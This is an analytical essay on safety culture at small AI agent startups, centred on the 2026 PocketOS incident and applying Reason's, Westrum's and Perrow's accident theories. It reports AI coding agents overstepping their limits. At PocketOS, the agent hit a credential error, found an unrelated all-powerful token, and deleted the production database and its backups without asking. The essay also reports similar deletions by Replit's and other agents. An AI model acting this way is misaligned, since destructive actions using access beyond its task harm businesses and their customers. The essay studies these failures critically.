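# Can small, fast-moving AI agent startups sustain a safety culture?

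## An agent startup and an accident at one

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or calling other services. An agent startup is a young company with few staff and limited funds that sells agents or relies on them to build and run its product. These companies put software that can take destructive actions into live business systems, and they release new versions often. It is an open question whether they can sustain a safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats hazards. Two theories of accidents, both older than AI agents, suggest opposite answers. One holds that well-organized operators can run hazardous systems with almost no serious failures, and the other holds that some systems will have accidents no matter what their operators do.

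In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small American software company, deleted the company's live database and left car rental firms across the country without their bookings. The accident is a good first case because both the founder and the hosting company published accounts of it.

### How an agent gets its powers

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that treats certain pieces of that text as instructions, carries them out, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces the next instruction. The loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished or a person stops it. The actions the program can carry out are called the agent's tools. A coding agent can usually read and edit files and run commands in a terminal, so it can do most of what a programmer can do from the keyboard.

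This loop is hard to describe without verbs like "decide". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, uses "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without attributing human-like intention to the software, which seems a sensible convention.

An agent's credentials limit what it can do outside the machine it runs on. To use another company's service, a program sends a request to that service's API (application programming interface), the set of commands the service accepts from other programs. The request includes a token, a long string of characters that works like a key. The service checks whether the token permits the request and, if so, carries it out, regardless of who is using the token.

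An agent on a programmer's laptop can get access in two ways. The programmer can grant it on purpose, for instance by logging in through a browser and picking the projects the agent may touch, or the agent can use a token stored in a file it is able to read. Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, now publishes instructions telling agents to pick the token with the narrowest permissions that will do the job. But those instructions are just more text for the model to process, and it is the token's own permissions that limit what the agent can do.

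### Selling agents and running on them

A startup has a limited number of months to find a product that enough people will pay for, and meanwhile it spends investors' money or its first customers' fees. It hires few engineers and rents nearly everything else, such as the AI model from one company and the servers and databases from another. A very small team could not run a product without renting. *Pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete*, by a founder who read about the accident, describes a firm of two people with five agents in production, one of which drafts onboarding emails for a consultancy. A firm that size presumably has nobody whose job is backups.

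The suppliers, such as Railway, are often startups themselves. In *Railway raises $100M Series B to unburden the builders*, Railway's founder, Cooper, pitched it as a cloud on which "you, or your agents" could launch software instantly.

Companies that sell agents and companies that run on them face different problems when something breaks. Replit sells a coding agent, and in July 2025 that agent deleted live data from a user's production database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases, better ways to roll changes back, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot touch live code. Replit could build these safeguards because the agent was its own product.

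PocketOS had no such option. It sells reservation and payment software to car rental companies, and it programmed with Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS could write rules for the agent to read and decide what to leave on its own machines, but it could not rewrite Cursor, retrain Claude or add a confirmation step to Railway's API.

PocketOS is a borderline agent startup. Some of its customers had subscribed for five years, so people rather than AI must have built the original product. But its founder, Jer Crane, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that he would go on using AI "every day for everything we're doing", so the company is close enough to an agent startup for its accident to be relevant.

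### The deletion

Crane posted his account on the social network X on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon". He also called it a Friday, and the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. All of this gives 24 April, which is the date in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a catalogue entry that links to his original post. (Leib puts the recovery on Sunday, "the day after the initial incident", which is a day out.)

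According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system where engineers test changes and mistakes should do no harm. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that one part of the system rejected the login details another part presented. Instead of stopping to ask someone, as a careful engineer would have, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the block of storage where a database keeps its files.

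To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains, but it also gave authority over everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the command `volumeDelete`, the volume's identification number and the token. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. This erased the production database and the backups attached to the volume. By Crane's account, it all took nine seconds.

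*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring AI losses, gives a slightly different order of events, in which the agent searches the code for a way forward, comes across the token and then uses it to delete. In Crane's version, the agent decided on deletion before it had the means. The order affects what would have stopped the agent, but neither account comes with a published log that could show which is right. The paper would grade the evidence higher if PocketOS had kept matched records of the prompts, the agent's plan, its tool calls and the credentials.

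Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, an answer that much of the press coverage quoted. Crane presents this as a written confession, but it deserves less weight than that, because a model asked for its reasons generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may not match what produced the command. The rule that the agent quoted back is more useful. It prohibited destructive "git commands" (git is a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume through a hosting company's API plainly breaks the spirit of that rule, though arguably not the letter. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which seems right whether or not the deletion broke the letter of the rule.

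### The outage and the recovery

Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored from the newest backup it could find, which was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers, the rental companies, reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up within those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment processor kept billing them.

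Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. He and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's message dated 27 April, probably because of time zones.

The phrase "30-hour outage" in the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is therefore not quite right. PocketOS was running again by the time Crane posted, but without three months of its records, which were missing for about two days. If the technical work took half an hour, most of those two days went on reaching someone who could solve the problem. Crane's post is confusing on this point, because he quotes an early reply from Cooper that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and later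 complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

### Where the founder and the supplier disagree

Both sides had interests to protect, since Crane had to answer to its customers and had contacted lawyers, and Railway had to reassure its other customers. They disagree on two facts.

The first is whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", the account with full control of a computer. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by listing four levels of access. An account token reaches everything the user can reach, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project and can be limited to a single environment, such as staging. OAuth lets a user grant specific permissions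 to an outside application. PocketOS's token was the broadest type. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

Railway's documentation supports part of each account. The current manual, Railway's *Public API*, lists the narrower tokens, so Crane was wrong about environments. But all three token types limit only where a token works, not which kinds of action it allows. The manual shows no way to create a token that can edit domains but not delete databases, which is what Crane needed. Even a project token might not have prevented the deletion. His customers' domains were presumably in the production environment, and as far as the manual shows, the delete command would still have worked there with a token made for that environment.

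The narrower tokens were also easy to miss. An older guide, Railway's *Use the Public API*, mentions only team and personal tokens. Around 2024 a customer asked on Railway's help forum for a key that would reach only a single project (pascal, in *API key with restricted scope?*). Staff answered that project tokens would do it. When his attempts kept failing, a staff member told him to use an account token instead, which would reach everything in his account. He eventually learned from studying Railway's command-line tool that project tokens had to go in a differently named field, which the manual had left out. He then wrote the correction, and Railway adopted it.

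Information Age reported that when critics said PocketOS had given its agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The agent did find the token, but somebody had left it where the agent could read it.

The second dispute is over the backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the delete command had made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. The data did come back, so a copy survived somewhere, but neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specified which one they used. Crane was right about the backups he could see and control. Railway's manual, *Backups*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and Railway's database guide now adds that these backups do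 not protect against deleting the volume itself. A customer, tlonny, had described the danger before the accident, writing "god-forbid I accidentally wipe prod only to discover backups are gone too" in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

What saved PocketOS, then, was a copy that its founder did not know about and could not reach without Railway's help.

### What Railway changed

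Within a week Railway had changed the command. Customers could already undo deletions made through the dashboard within 48 hours, but deletions made through the API took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, describes a release that gave API deletions the same 48 hours. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had also added a delay before backups are deleted, and that it would review how customers choose a token's level of access.

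Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. Railway instead gave him a way to undo deletions, which helps only if somebody notices in time. In May, a customer who had accidentally replaced a production volume asked for help (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*). Staff answered that the 48-hour window covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, and that customers have to switch on backups themselves. Abdelwahab's assurance that the problem "can't happen moving forward" holds for the exact command PocketOS's agent sent, but it is less convincing for similar commands.

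Meanwhile, Railway kept releasing features. Its published list shows a new way for agents to connect remotely on 17 April, Railway's own agent on 24 April (the day of the accident), deletions that can be undone on 1 May, and easier agent setup on 8 May.

Agents have since deleted data elsewhere. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had removed 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Another agent wiped a finished television season from a production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

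Crane wrote in his post that the failures at his suppliers had made the accident "not only possible but inevitable", but he also listed five changes that he thought would prevent another, including narrower tokens and backups stored elsewhere. This leaves open whether better habits at PocketOS or its suppliers would have prevented the loss, or whether such systems will keep producing failures of this kind regardless of the habits of the people who run them.

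## What a safety culture is and how to recognise one

Without some way to tell good habits from luck, it is hard to judge whether better habits would have saved PocketOS's data. A company that has never lost a database may have looked after its databases well, or it may be too new to have lost one yet. "Safety culture" is the usual name for the difference, though people have argued about what the term means for about as long as they have used it.

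### Where the term comes from

The sociologist Silbey searched news and academic databases for the phrase "safety culture" and found no uses before 1980 (*Taming Prometheus*, 2009). An early use followed the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, when a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the US and other countries. Eight months after the disaster, Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident.

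The term "safety culture" got its technical meaning from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its nuclear safety advisory group, INSAG, used the term in a 1986 report on Chernobyl but did not define it precisely until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4. That report defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures, "as an overriding priority", that nuclear plant safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". A 2016 version of the definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, refers to "protection and safety" and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

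The definition is hard to apply because it gives no way to judge "significance". For example, it would not have helped PocketOS decide, before 24 April 2026, how much attention an old token in an unrelated file warranted.

INSAG-4 is more useful on how to find evidence of a safety culture. It anticipates that every organization will respond "But this is what we do already", so it includes well over a hundred questions for organizations to examine themselves with. One is whether staff report errors that did no harm. Another is what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake. INSAG-4 also says that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. Some of its advice doesn't transfer to a startup, because it assumes enough experienced staff to work without haste and, in large organizations, a separate unit to watch over safety.

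### Reason's four parts and Westrum's three types

The psychologist Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, called INSAG-4's definition a "motherhood" statement because it specified an ideal without the means of reaching it. He preferred to talk about an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system have up-to-date knowledge of the factors that determine its safety, including human and organizational ones. That knowledge comes largely from the people nearest the hazard, so the organization needs a reporting culture, in which they report their own errors and near misses. They will do that only in a just culture, where they trust that they won't be punished for honest reports and know which acts will still be punished. In a learning culture, the organization draws the right conclusions from the reports and makes the necessary reforms. Reason also included a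 flexible culture, in which control passes to whoever knows the task best during an emergency and returns to the usual hierarchy afterwards.

Reason's evidence is mixed. In 1995 the risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, and he credited safety culture with the "lion's share" of that variation. He gave no calculation, and airlines also differ in money and national circumstances. His figures on reporting are better. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, and reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. Between early 1993 and early 1995, the number of reported incidents it rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds. But Reason also cites a Swedish study, mainly of accidents to individual workers, in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions but no significant fall in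 accidents. After training in what counted as an incident, injuries became 56 per cent less severe but no less frequent.

Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, classified organizations by how information flows through them. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, from a research program on software delivery, sets out his three types:

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
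|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented towards | Power | Rules | Performance |
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High |
| People who bring bad news | Punished | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared |

The last row and the idea of training messengers follow the wording in *Westrum Typology*, an online tool for assessing a workplace. Suppose an engineer notices a token that could delete every customer's data. In a pathological firm, the engineer keeps quiet. In a bureaucratic one, the engineer tells someone, who answers that tokens are another person's job. In a generative firm, somebody replaces the token that afternoon and looks for others like it. But Westrum's types describe how a firm handles information, and a firm can share bad news freely and still decide to ship.

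### What people mistake for it

Researchers often measure safety culture with a staff questionnaire. Questionnaires capture what people think and feel about safety on the day they answer, which is usually called safety climate. Silbey criticises much of the research for treating climate and culture as the same. The method is even weaker in a firm of ten, because colleagues can guess who gave a negative answer.

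Other convenient numbers can mislead. After an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had relied heavily on rates of individual injuries from slips and falls. Silbey recounts that because these rates were improving, BP wrongly believed it was also controlling the risks built into the design and management of its plants.

A software company's equivalent of the injury rate is probably uptime, the share of the time its service is working, which is a measure of reliability. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies to AI the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Railway's delete command worked reliably when it erased PocketOS's database. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction using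 the software industry's own practice. Site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running, accepts a planned amount of failure, whereas safety work tries to avoid certain losses altogether.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* defines security culture separately from safety culture but treats the two as related. Security is about people who mean harm, such as thieves and saboteurs, and nobody attacked PocketOS. Safety and security overlap in practice, because a token with narrow permissions limits what either a thief or a misdirected agent can do.

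Written policy is easy to mistake for culture. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* follows the management scholar Edgar Schein in dividing an organization's culture into three layers: visible artifacts, the beliefs and values that people profess, and underlying assumptions that they no longer notice. A policy document belongs to the first two layers. Schein, as quoted in *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advises looking for places where people's behavior conflicts with what is written in the documents, and then finding out what drives the behavior.

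Schein (2014) describes a hospital where rules and persuasion had failed to get enough doctors to wash their hands, until someone sincerely asked a group of them why they didn't. They complained of inconvenience and lost time, so the hospital put easy washing stations all over the building.

### Whether anyone can build one on purpose

Reason writes that some people think a culture is something an organization "has", which managers can change, while others think it is something an organization "is", which grows out of everyone's values and beliefs. He takes the first view. Following the anthropologist Geert Hofstede, he accepts that adults' shared values rarely change as planned, but argues that their shared practices change when structures and systems do. The IAEA still takes roughly this view. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a model that organizations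 can use to set goals, make changes and measure their progress.

Silbey thinks this gets culture wrong. She describes culture as the setting in which people make sense of what they do, which managers cannot adjust to produce a chosen result. She also objects that talk of safety culture leaves out power. The workers who know most about a hazard often can't persuade anyone above them, and may then get the blame for the accident. BP, for instance, named worker fatigue as a root cause at Texas City. The panel replied that BP's managers had chosen to rely on routine overtime instead of hiring. At an agent startup, the blame can fall lower still, on the software, as it did in much of the coverage of PocketOS.

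Kroll and his co-authors apply Silbey's warning to AI companies under the heading "Culture is not an operating system", arguing that engineers tend to treat culture as one more component to install. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect because the rest of the team saw the dissent as a formality. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the override holds only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe. Kroll and his colleagues draw on past disasters and earlier research and have no measurements from AI startups, so their argument is only an analogy, though a well-supported one.

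Reason claims only that managers can change practices, and Silbey doesn't deny it. They disagree about whether the new practices will last once they conflict with a powerful person's interests. In a startup, changing the practices is easy, since a founder can set up a reporting channel in a few hours. A warning is also less likely to get lost than at BP, because it passes through fewer layers of management. But the founder also decides people's pay and answers to the investors, and an engineer whose warning the founder rejects has nobody else in the company to take it to.

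### Four signs in a firm of ten

A few of INSAG-4's questions apply to a very small company, though many suit a power station with shifts and a plant manager. Those few work best as questions about the last time something happened, because almost anyone can describe a good policy.

1. Who can stop a release, and when did somebody last do it?
2. Do people report near misses, and what was the latest one?
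3. What happened to the person who reported it?
4. When a deadline last slipped, what did the firm cut?

A good answer on who can stop a release names someone other than the founder and gives a date. "Anyone can raise a concern" is a weak answer because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, permission to raise a concern doesn't prevent the outcome unless the organization agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. At a firm that releases several times a day, the authority to stop a release also needs to cover switching off a running agent.

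Most near misses at an agent startup show up in the logs. For example, an agent tries to delete a table but lacks permission, or opens a file of passwords and does nothing with them. The customer who worried on Railway's forum about losing his backups along with his data was reporting this kind of hazard before PocketOS ran into it. A firm with no recorded near misses might have had none, but if its agents take thousands of actions a week, it is more likely that nobody is looking for them.

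The treatment of people who report problems matters more in a small firm than in an airline. Reason lists five things that make reporting schemes work: protection from discipline, confidentiality, a separation between those who collect reports and those who can punish, quick feedback, and an easy form. A firm of ten loses confidentiality and separation, because Reason concedes that small companies can hardly ever guarantee anonymity, and the founder is usually both the person who hears the report and the person who can fire the reporter. The firm must then rely on the founder's promise not to punish reporters, quick feedback and an easy form. The aviation specialists Reason quotes warn that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of reports.

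Deadlines show what a firm treats as optional. Kroll and colleagues observe that organizations often make up lost time by cutting into their safety margins. Their example is the USS *Scorpion*, an American submarine lost after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. In a startup, the equivalent work might be the test that restores a backup or the review of what an agent's tokens allow. It is a good sign if the firm kept that work and dropped a feature or moved the date instead.

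Good answers to these four questions are signs of good habits, but a firm with good habits can still have an accident. A ten-person firm could do well on all four without knowing that its backups were stored on the volume they were meant to protect. A firm too young to have missed a deadline can't answer the last question, and its result there should count as unknown rather than as a pass.

### What it takes to sustain one

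Reason's ideal safety culture keeps working "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns". This is a demanding standard for a startup, whose culture may be little more than the founder's personality. Sustaining a safety culture there can mean that the four answers stay good through a funding round, a doubling of staff and a bad quarter. A funding round brings in owners who expect growth. When the staff doubles, half of them never saw how the others learned to be careful. In a bad quarter there is no spare time or money, and every check looks like an expense. The choice of these three events is somewhat arbitrary, but most startups that survive will go through all of them.

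A hypothetical startup has three careful founders, an agent that matches invoices to payments, and no written rules. Any founder can hold a release by objecting, and one did last month. They discuss near misses over lunch, nobody resents hearing about them, and when they run late they drop a feature. The startup shows all four signs of a safety culture, so its lack of written rules doesn't disqualify it.

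They are also passing under easy conditions, as three equal owners who share an office and can't fire one another. Their first employee will not have been at those lunches. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* describes a later interpretation of the accident, in which the operators put the reactor in a dangerous state without violating vital policies, because nobody had articulated any. The plant's staff also hadn't been told how hazardous that type of reactor was at low power. A new engineer who doesn't know which token can delete the customers' records is in much the same position. The founders have a safety culture, but nothing yet suggests that it would survive if the staff doubled.

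A hypothetical firm of ten has a full policy binder, written because a large customer asked for one. The binder gives every engineer the right to stop a release, but the last engineer who tried lost the argument to the head of sales within the hour. Nobody has filled in the incident form for a year. When someone mentioned that an agent had emailed one client's figures to another, the founder asked them to fix it quietly and later gave the project to somebody else. The binder also requires a monthly restore test, but the last one took place in the spring, before a launch that ran late. This firm fails on every sign, although anyone who read only its documents would probably rate it above the three founders.

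The binder still has some value. Kroll and colleagues say that documents do very little on their own but can be crucial when people use them to work through decisions, and this firm at least has a rule that the overruled engineer can point to. Schein's hospital example suggests starting by sincerely asking the ten people why nobody fills in the form.

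## Normal accident theory applied to agent products

The firm with the binder would probably have fewer accidents if somebody found out why nobody fills in the form and fixed the cause. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no such improvement can prevent every accident. He was responding to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He prepared a paper on its organizational side for the President's Commission, published *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and set out the full theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

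### Perrow's argument

The argument starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry by Perrow, lists what can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Designers therefore add backups and alarms, which handle most failures.

Some failures get past these defences because of interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see at the time. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of reading notes on the book, reproduces the case of a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room, so oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody was watching for a connection between the cargo and the engines because none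 had been designed. Designers can't check for every such connection either. SINTEF's *organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian research report, points out that combinations of failures far outnumber single ones. With 50 parts, for example, there are 50 possible single failures and 19,600 combinations of three.

A system is tightly coupled when there is no slack between its steps and no substitutes are available. Slack is spare time, people or money that an organization can use to handle an unexpected problem. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can intervene, as in a runaway chemical reaction. A university is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision.

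These two properties call for opposite kinds of control. When parts interact in unexpected ways, only the people closest to them can work out what is happening, so those people need to be free to act on their own judgment. When failures spread fast, there is no time to work out what is happening, so everyone has to follow procedures set in advance by someone who can see the whole system. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to do both. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have an accident eventually, however well people run it. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, though he expected them to be rare.

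The Three Mile Island accident combined four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and Perrow says the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. For instance, the operators knew what command the control system had sent to a valve, but they couldn't see what the valve had done. They cut back the cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and this made things worse. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits the saving of the rest to someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw what the others had missed.

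Perrow's chart sorts whole industries by the two properties. Interactions are linear when they follow a sequence that people expect and can see. The table gives some of his examples and the form of control that SINTEF derives from his argument.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, railways. Control centrally. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft. Needs central and local control at once. |
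| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices, trade schools. Either form works. | Universities, research firms, mining. Control locally. |

Normal accident theory is about system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that people could have anticipated, as when a dam gives way and floods the valley below. Perrow writes that component failure accidents are vastly more frequent and that people could prevent them. In his purest case of a system accident, no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. He excludes the Challenger, Chernobyl, Bhopal and Exxon Valdez disasters from the category because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

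### Where agents belong on the chart

Perrow's chart is older than AI agents, though in his encyclopedia entry he mentions software failures as a possible addition. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) extended the theory to AI before coding agents were in common use. It argued that giving AI a broader role in a system makes the system harder to understand and so more prone to normal accidents. That seems plausible, but agent products differ too much to share one place on the chart. A product's place depends mostly on five features.

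The most distinctive feature is the open-ended choice of actions. An ordinary program takes only the steps a programmer wrote, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Nobody can list beforehand every way it might connect one part of a business to another, which makes the system complex. The open-ended choice also looks like loose coupling, because Perrow counts alternative methods as a safety margin that lets people take another route when one is blocked. PocketOS's agent also took another route when it was blocked, and it deleted the volume. Alternatives add safety only if whoever chooses between them can tell which ones are harmless.

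A shared credential is what Perrow calls a common-mode connection, a single part that serves several functions and can therefore spread problems between them. PocketOS's token connected its web domains to its database, though the two had no reason to affect each other. Permissions that carry little risk separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can do what neither permission alone would allow and send one client's figures to another, as happened at the firm with the binder.

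Most agents also work through a chain of services run by other companies. The agent receives a reply from each service but can't directly see what the service did. Perrow lists such indirect information as a source of complexity, and the valve at Three Mile Island is an example. People have the same difficulty, as when PocketOS's backups looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard while a copy still existed at another site.

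Machine speed makes agent products tightly coupled, since nobody can step in during a nine-second accident. But the speed is partly optional, and much of the tight coupling exists because somebody found it convenient. Unlike a chemical plant, which can't postpone a reaction, a hosting company can wait two days before erasing a customer's data, as Railway now does for volumes deleted through its API.

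The speed matters more when the actions can't be undone. A programmer can reverse an agent's edit to a file if the firm keeps earlier versions, but nobody can reliably take back an email or a payment. Perrow observes that people can often improvise a recovery in loosely coupled systems, whereas in tightly coupled ones the means of recovery must be in place beforehand.

Consider an agent that drafts onboarding emails for a person to approve and can do nothing else. Its text is unpredictable, but it affects customers only through the person who presses send. A draft can wait until Monday, and if the agent stops working, someone can write the email by hand. This product belongs in the bottom half of the chart, and a bad email that slips through is a component failure. Now give the same agent the password to the mail account, access to the customer database and a token for the hosting company.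 It moves to the top right, next to the chemical plants, although the model inside it hasn't changed. (The damage it could do is of course much smaller than a chemical plant's. The chart says nothing about the size of the loss.)

A product can also shift between loose and tight coupling without anyone deciding that it should. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2008) describes Scott Snook's study of two American helicopters that American fighter jets shot down over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook couldn't tell whether to call the operation tightly or loosely coupled, and concluded that it had shifted between the two over time. Anyone who classified PocketOS's agent by its assigned task in staging would have called it loosely coupled, which was wrong because of a token in one file.

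### Discretion and rules inside an agent

Perrow's conflict over control also applies to agents, with the agent in the operator's place. Complex systems need discretion close to the problem, where the agent is, but tightly coupled systems need strict rules set in advance. PocketOS had some of each, and both failed. Its rule against destructive git commands didn't cover a request to a hosting company, and the agent based its response to the credential mismatch on a guess. More rules would still have missed something, and giving the agent more discretion would have led to more guesses. This conflict is the part of the PocketOS accident that best fits Perrow's theory.

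*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes a partial solution. Local discretion is fairly safe when people can use it only to move towards a safe state. For example, an agent could be allowed to stop at any time but need permission to delete anything. Even stopping isn't always safe, though. The paper mentions pilots who abandoned a landing at a busy airport and came too close to planes taking off on a crossing runway. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old place and some in the new.

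### Was PocketOS a system accident?

The classification matters because, on Perrow's account, people can prevent component failure accidents.

The PocketOS deletion was arguably a system accident. At least four conditions had to combine: a token in a file the agent could read, permissions on that token that went far beyond its purpose, a delete command that took effect at once, and backups that disappeared with the volume. None would have erased the data alone, and no single company was in a good position to see all four, since Railway didn't know what was in PocketOS's files and Crane didn't know how much his token could do. Perrow says that the failures in a system accident are usually incomprehensible for some critical period, and for more than thirty hours Railway couldn't say whether the data was recoverable.

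The case for calling PocketOS a component failure accident is stronger. All four conditions were familiar hazards, and a Railway customer had already described losing a production database and its backups together. People had also made avoidable mistakes in where they left the token and how they designed the delete command. If Perrow's definition excludes Bhopal and Chernobyl because of avoidable mistakes, it would seem to exclude PocketOS too.

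SINTEF had to make a similar judgment about Åsta, where two trains collided on a single-track line in Norway. A single error was enough to cause the collision. A similar accident had happened in 1975, and several people had warned of another. SINTEF could not make a strong case that Åsta was a system accident, because the line lacked defences, and Perrow's theory is about defences that make a system too opaque to understand. PocketOS lacked defences in much the same way. SINTEF did find some support for calling Åsta a system accident. The control centre could not reach the train crews, so they were acting on their own in a system that needed central control, as PocketOS's agent was.

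Any remaining doubt is mostly about whose anticipation counts. Leveson and colleagues note that only anticipation separates Perrow's two categories. If one customer's post on a help forum counts, almost no accident will qualify as a system accident, but if only the operator's knowledge counts, a firm can turn any accident into a system accident by being ignorant enough. Either way, a narrower token, or a backup that PocketOS controlled somewhere else, would have prevented most of the loss, so Perrow's theory does not excuse either company.

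Coupling was also looser outside the database than inside it. Rental companies rebuilt their bookings from records that nobody had intended as a backup. Perrow saw something similar in the Y2K bug, when many computers failed but the failures stayed isolated. He took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, even if individual systems were still tightly coupled.

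### Objections to the theory

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, has ill-defined concepts and is of little use for policy. The PocketOS case supports his first point, and Perrow himself says that most accidents are ordinary component failures. Perrow would reply that system accidents consist of small failures, and that pressure to produce creates more of them. If so, a firm that fixes its ordinary weaknesses also leaves fewer failures that can interact. But fixing them is good advice whether or not the theory is true, so this reply does little to support the theory.

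Leveson and colleagues are partly unfair when they say that Perrow doesn't define coupling. *When accidents are normal*, an essay on his book, quotes him defining tight coupling as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". But he doesn't provide a way to measure complexity or coupling, so two people can put the same product in different cells of his grid.

Some researchers have since tried to measure what Perrow described. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. He represented the system as a graph of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, and took 15 measurements of it, such as the number of independent paths. Five of the 15 correlated with participants' ratings of how predictable, observable and usable the system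 was, and all three ratings fell as complexity rose. So at least part of what Perrow called complexity can be measured in software. But Sammarco compared his measures with people's perceptions rather than with accidents, and none of the measures covers coupling.

Wolf's refinery study, which Sammarco summarizes, is closer to a real test. Wolf built an index of complexity from the number of process units, pipes and connection points in each refinery. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. A startup could build a roughly comparable index by counting the services and commands that each of its access tokens reaches. The count would show what an agent could access but not which route it would take, because an agent's route isn't fixed like a refinery's pipes.

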